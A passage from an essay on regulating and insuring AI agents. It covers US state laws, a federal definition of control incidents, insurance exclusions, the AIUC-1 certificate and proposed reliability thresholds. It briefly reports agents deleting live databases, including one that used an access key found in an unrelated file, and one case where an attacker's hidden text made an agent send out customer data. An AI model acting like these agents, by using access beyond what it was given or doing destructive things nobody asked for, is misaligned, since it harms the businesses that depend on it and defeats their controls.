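American states have started to regulate the companies that develop AI models. The dates below come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) and Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

| Rule | Date | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
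| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | Annual independent audits, starting in 2028 |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Signed in September 2026 | Six companies to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 |

The six companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord's minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so an auditor who starts on time may have to begin without them.

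These rules are aimed at catastrophes. California counts an incident as critical if, for example, a company loses control of a model and someone is hurt, or if a catastrophic risk comes about, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. None of the three database deletions described earlier comes close to that. The duties also fall on the model's developer, while two of the deletions depended on how a customer or hosting company had set up its permissions. For example, an auditor at Anthropic would not see the access key that PocketOS left in a file.

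Audits of developers could still help indirectly, because a fault in a model affects every agent built on it. An auditor might notice that a new model cheats more often than the last one. But the public would have no count of agents' wrong refunds or lost records. By contrast, Waymo has to report its self-driving cars' crashes.

### Which agent failures count as incidents

In May 2026 NIST staff were still working out how to handle AI incidents. Raunak and Cihon (2026) subtitled their workshop slides, *AI Incident Management*, "Sketching the Problem Space". NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from the same day, distinguishes a formal report to a government body from the continuing exchange of safety information among companies, researchers and governments.

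Five months later the government had a definition. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) comes from NIST and two security agencies, and "super intelligence" is now the US government's term for AI. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have led to one. Applied to failures of ordinary agents, the definition gives these results:

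| Failure | Control incident? |
|---|---|
| Replit's agent changes a live database during a code freeze | Yes |
| PocketOS's agent finds a key in an unrelated file and deletes live data with it | Probably |
| Grigorev's agent, asked to remove duplicates, also deletes the live database | Unclear |
| An agent with permission to issue refunds pays the wrong amount | No |
| An attacker's hidden text makes an agent send out customers' data | No, because the definition treats the attacker's text as an instruction |

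The definition therefore covers agents that exceed their limits but leaves out those that make mistakes within them, which are probably far more common.

The ten practices are voluntary. The agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents, but say companies using such agents may apply them too. Much of the advice would suit an ordinary business. It includes giving an agent only the access its task needs, stating the task's limits in its instructions, and building a quick way to stop it. Companies should also expect agents to find and exploit configuration mistakes often, as PocketOS's agent did. The advice is codified knowledge in Shaw's sense, and matches what Pan and colleagues saw successful teams doing a year earlier. The agencies leave a common scale for the severity of incidents to future work. Without one, companies can't readily compare their records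 or set different limits for minor and serious failures.

### Exclusions and specialist cover

Insurers have reason to care about the small failures that the laws leave out. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada pay a passenger about C$800 after its chatbot gave him wrong information about a discount for bereaved travellers. Insure Your Agent, a site that promotes cover for agents, claims that insurers are adding AI exclusions when customers renew their policies. The claim is advertising, but it has some support. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Nobody appears to have published how many insurers use them.

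One reason for insurers to be cautious is that many customers' agents can fail together. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer will pay out between about $70 million and $130 million in almost every year, and can set its prices to cover that. If all the companies use the same model, and there is a 1% chance each year that a fault in it hits all of them, the average annual cost is still $100 million, but a year with such a fault costs $10 billion. Boilers were much easier to insure because they rarely exploded on the same day for a shared reason.

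Some insurers sell specialist cover instead. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. Armilla assesses an AI system before covering it, and the policy pays if the system later performs worse than expected and causes a loss. This kind of policy gives somebody other than the supplier a financial reason to measure reliability, as boiler insurance did. It suits occasional large losses better than routine ones. An agent that gets one refund in 1,000 wrong makes a predictable number of mistakes, and a company can budget for them.

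### The AIUC-1 certificate

The most developed certification scheme for agents is AIUC-1, which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that the startup raised $15 million from investors including Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser describes more than 50 controls in six areas, including reliability. Suppliers undergo an annual audit and quarterly technical retests. Quarterly testing makes sense when suppliers replace models every few months. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest results and check which model version they cover.

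According to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*, the voice-software company ElevenLabs was the first to get a policy for AI voice agents through AIUC-1, which tests agents with more than 5,000 simulated attacks. If an agent passed 5,000 independent tests without a failure, its failure rate on tests of that kind would be below about 0.06%. But attacks are not a sample of ordinary work, so a pass is weak evidence of how often the agent will misread a routine request.

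AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Zeltser compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings were too generous. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if the agents they certified failed. The same incentive worked well at Hartford Steam Boiler, which inspected the boilers it insured. Its strength at AIUC depends on how much of each loss the company bears itself. With $15 million in seed funding, AIUC could not have paid many large claims, and it earns fees from certificates long before most claims arrive.

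Auditors and suppliers also profit. Suppliers choose and pay their own auditors, who compete for repeat business. LRQA, an assurance firm that promotes AIUC-1 as a way to "adopt AI agents with confidence", sells related services. Suppliers get a certificate to show nervous customers. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit, began letting certified companies display an AIUC-1 mark in its public registry, and said the mark would identify providers of safe and reliable agents. That claim is stronger than the certificate supports, because AIUC-1 does not define "agent" and so leaves suppliers to decide which product to certify and which tools and data to include. Zeltser regards a report as useful evidence that someone tested controls specific to agents, which seems about right.

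### Whether to set thresholds now

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton propose that an organisation require minimum scores for consistency and safety before it moves an agent from a pilot into live use, much as an aircraft needs certification before it enters service. The requirements would rise with the agent's independence. A customer-service agent might have to meet thresholds for consistency and predictability, while one that writes code would face stricter rules on destructive commands. They do not say what the minimum scores should be. They argue that passing should be necessary for release but never sufficient, and warn that developers could learn to score well without fixing the underlying faults and that companies could use a good score to justify releasing an agent too early.

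Because the study's consistency score also rewards reliable failure, a threshold for consistency would need one for accuracy beside it.

The main objection to setting standards early is that they would turn immature practice into law. Brunel raised it in 1848, when the Royal Commission on iron bridges asked for his views. He feared that rules would hold back improvement by "recording and registering as law the prejudices or errors of to-day". A standard for agents that copied the faulty consistency formula in the Princeton study's preprint would have needed formal revision once readers found the mistake. Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer steps than beginners do. A 2025 rule requiring people to approve every step would therefore have imposed the beginners' method on everyone before anybody knew which method catches more errors.

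This is a good argument against putting a pass mark for today's metrics into law, but a poor one against requiring separate test and live databases, restricted access keys, and backups that an agent can't delete. Engineers settled on those practices long before language models, and they will still make sense when the models change. Waiting also has a drawback, since without a general rule each supplier's fix protects only its own customers.

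A better first step for failure rates would be to require suppliers to publish them, measured in a common way, without yet setting a limit. Rabanser and colleagues hope that developers will start reporting reliability alongside accuracy. With published rates, buyers could compare agents and insurers would have a basis for their prices. In the meantime, a company can set thresholds using its own refund cases and change them the following week if they prove wrong.
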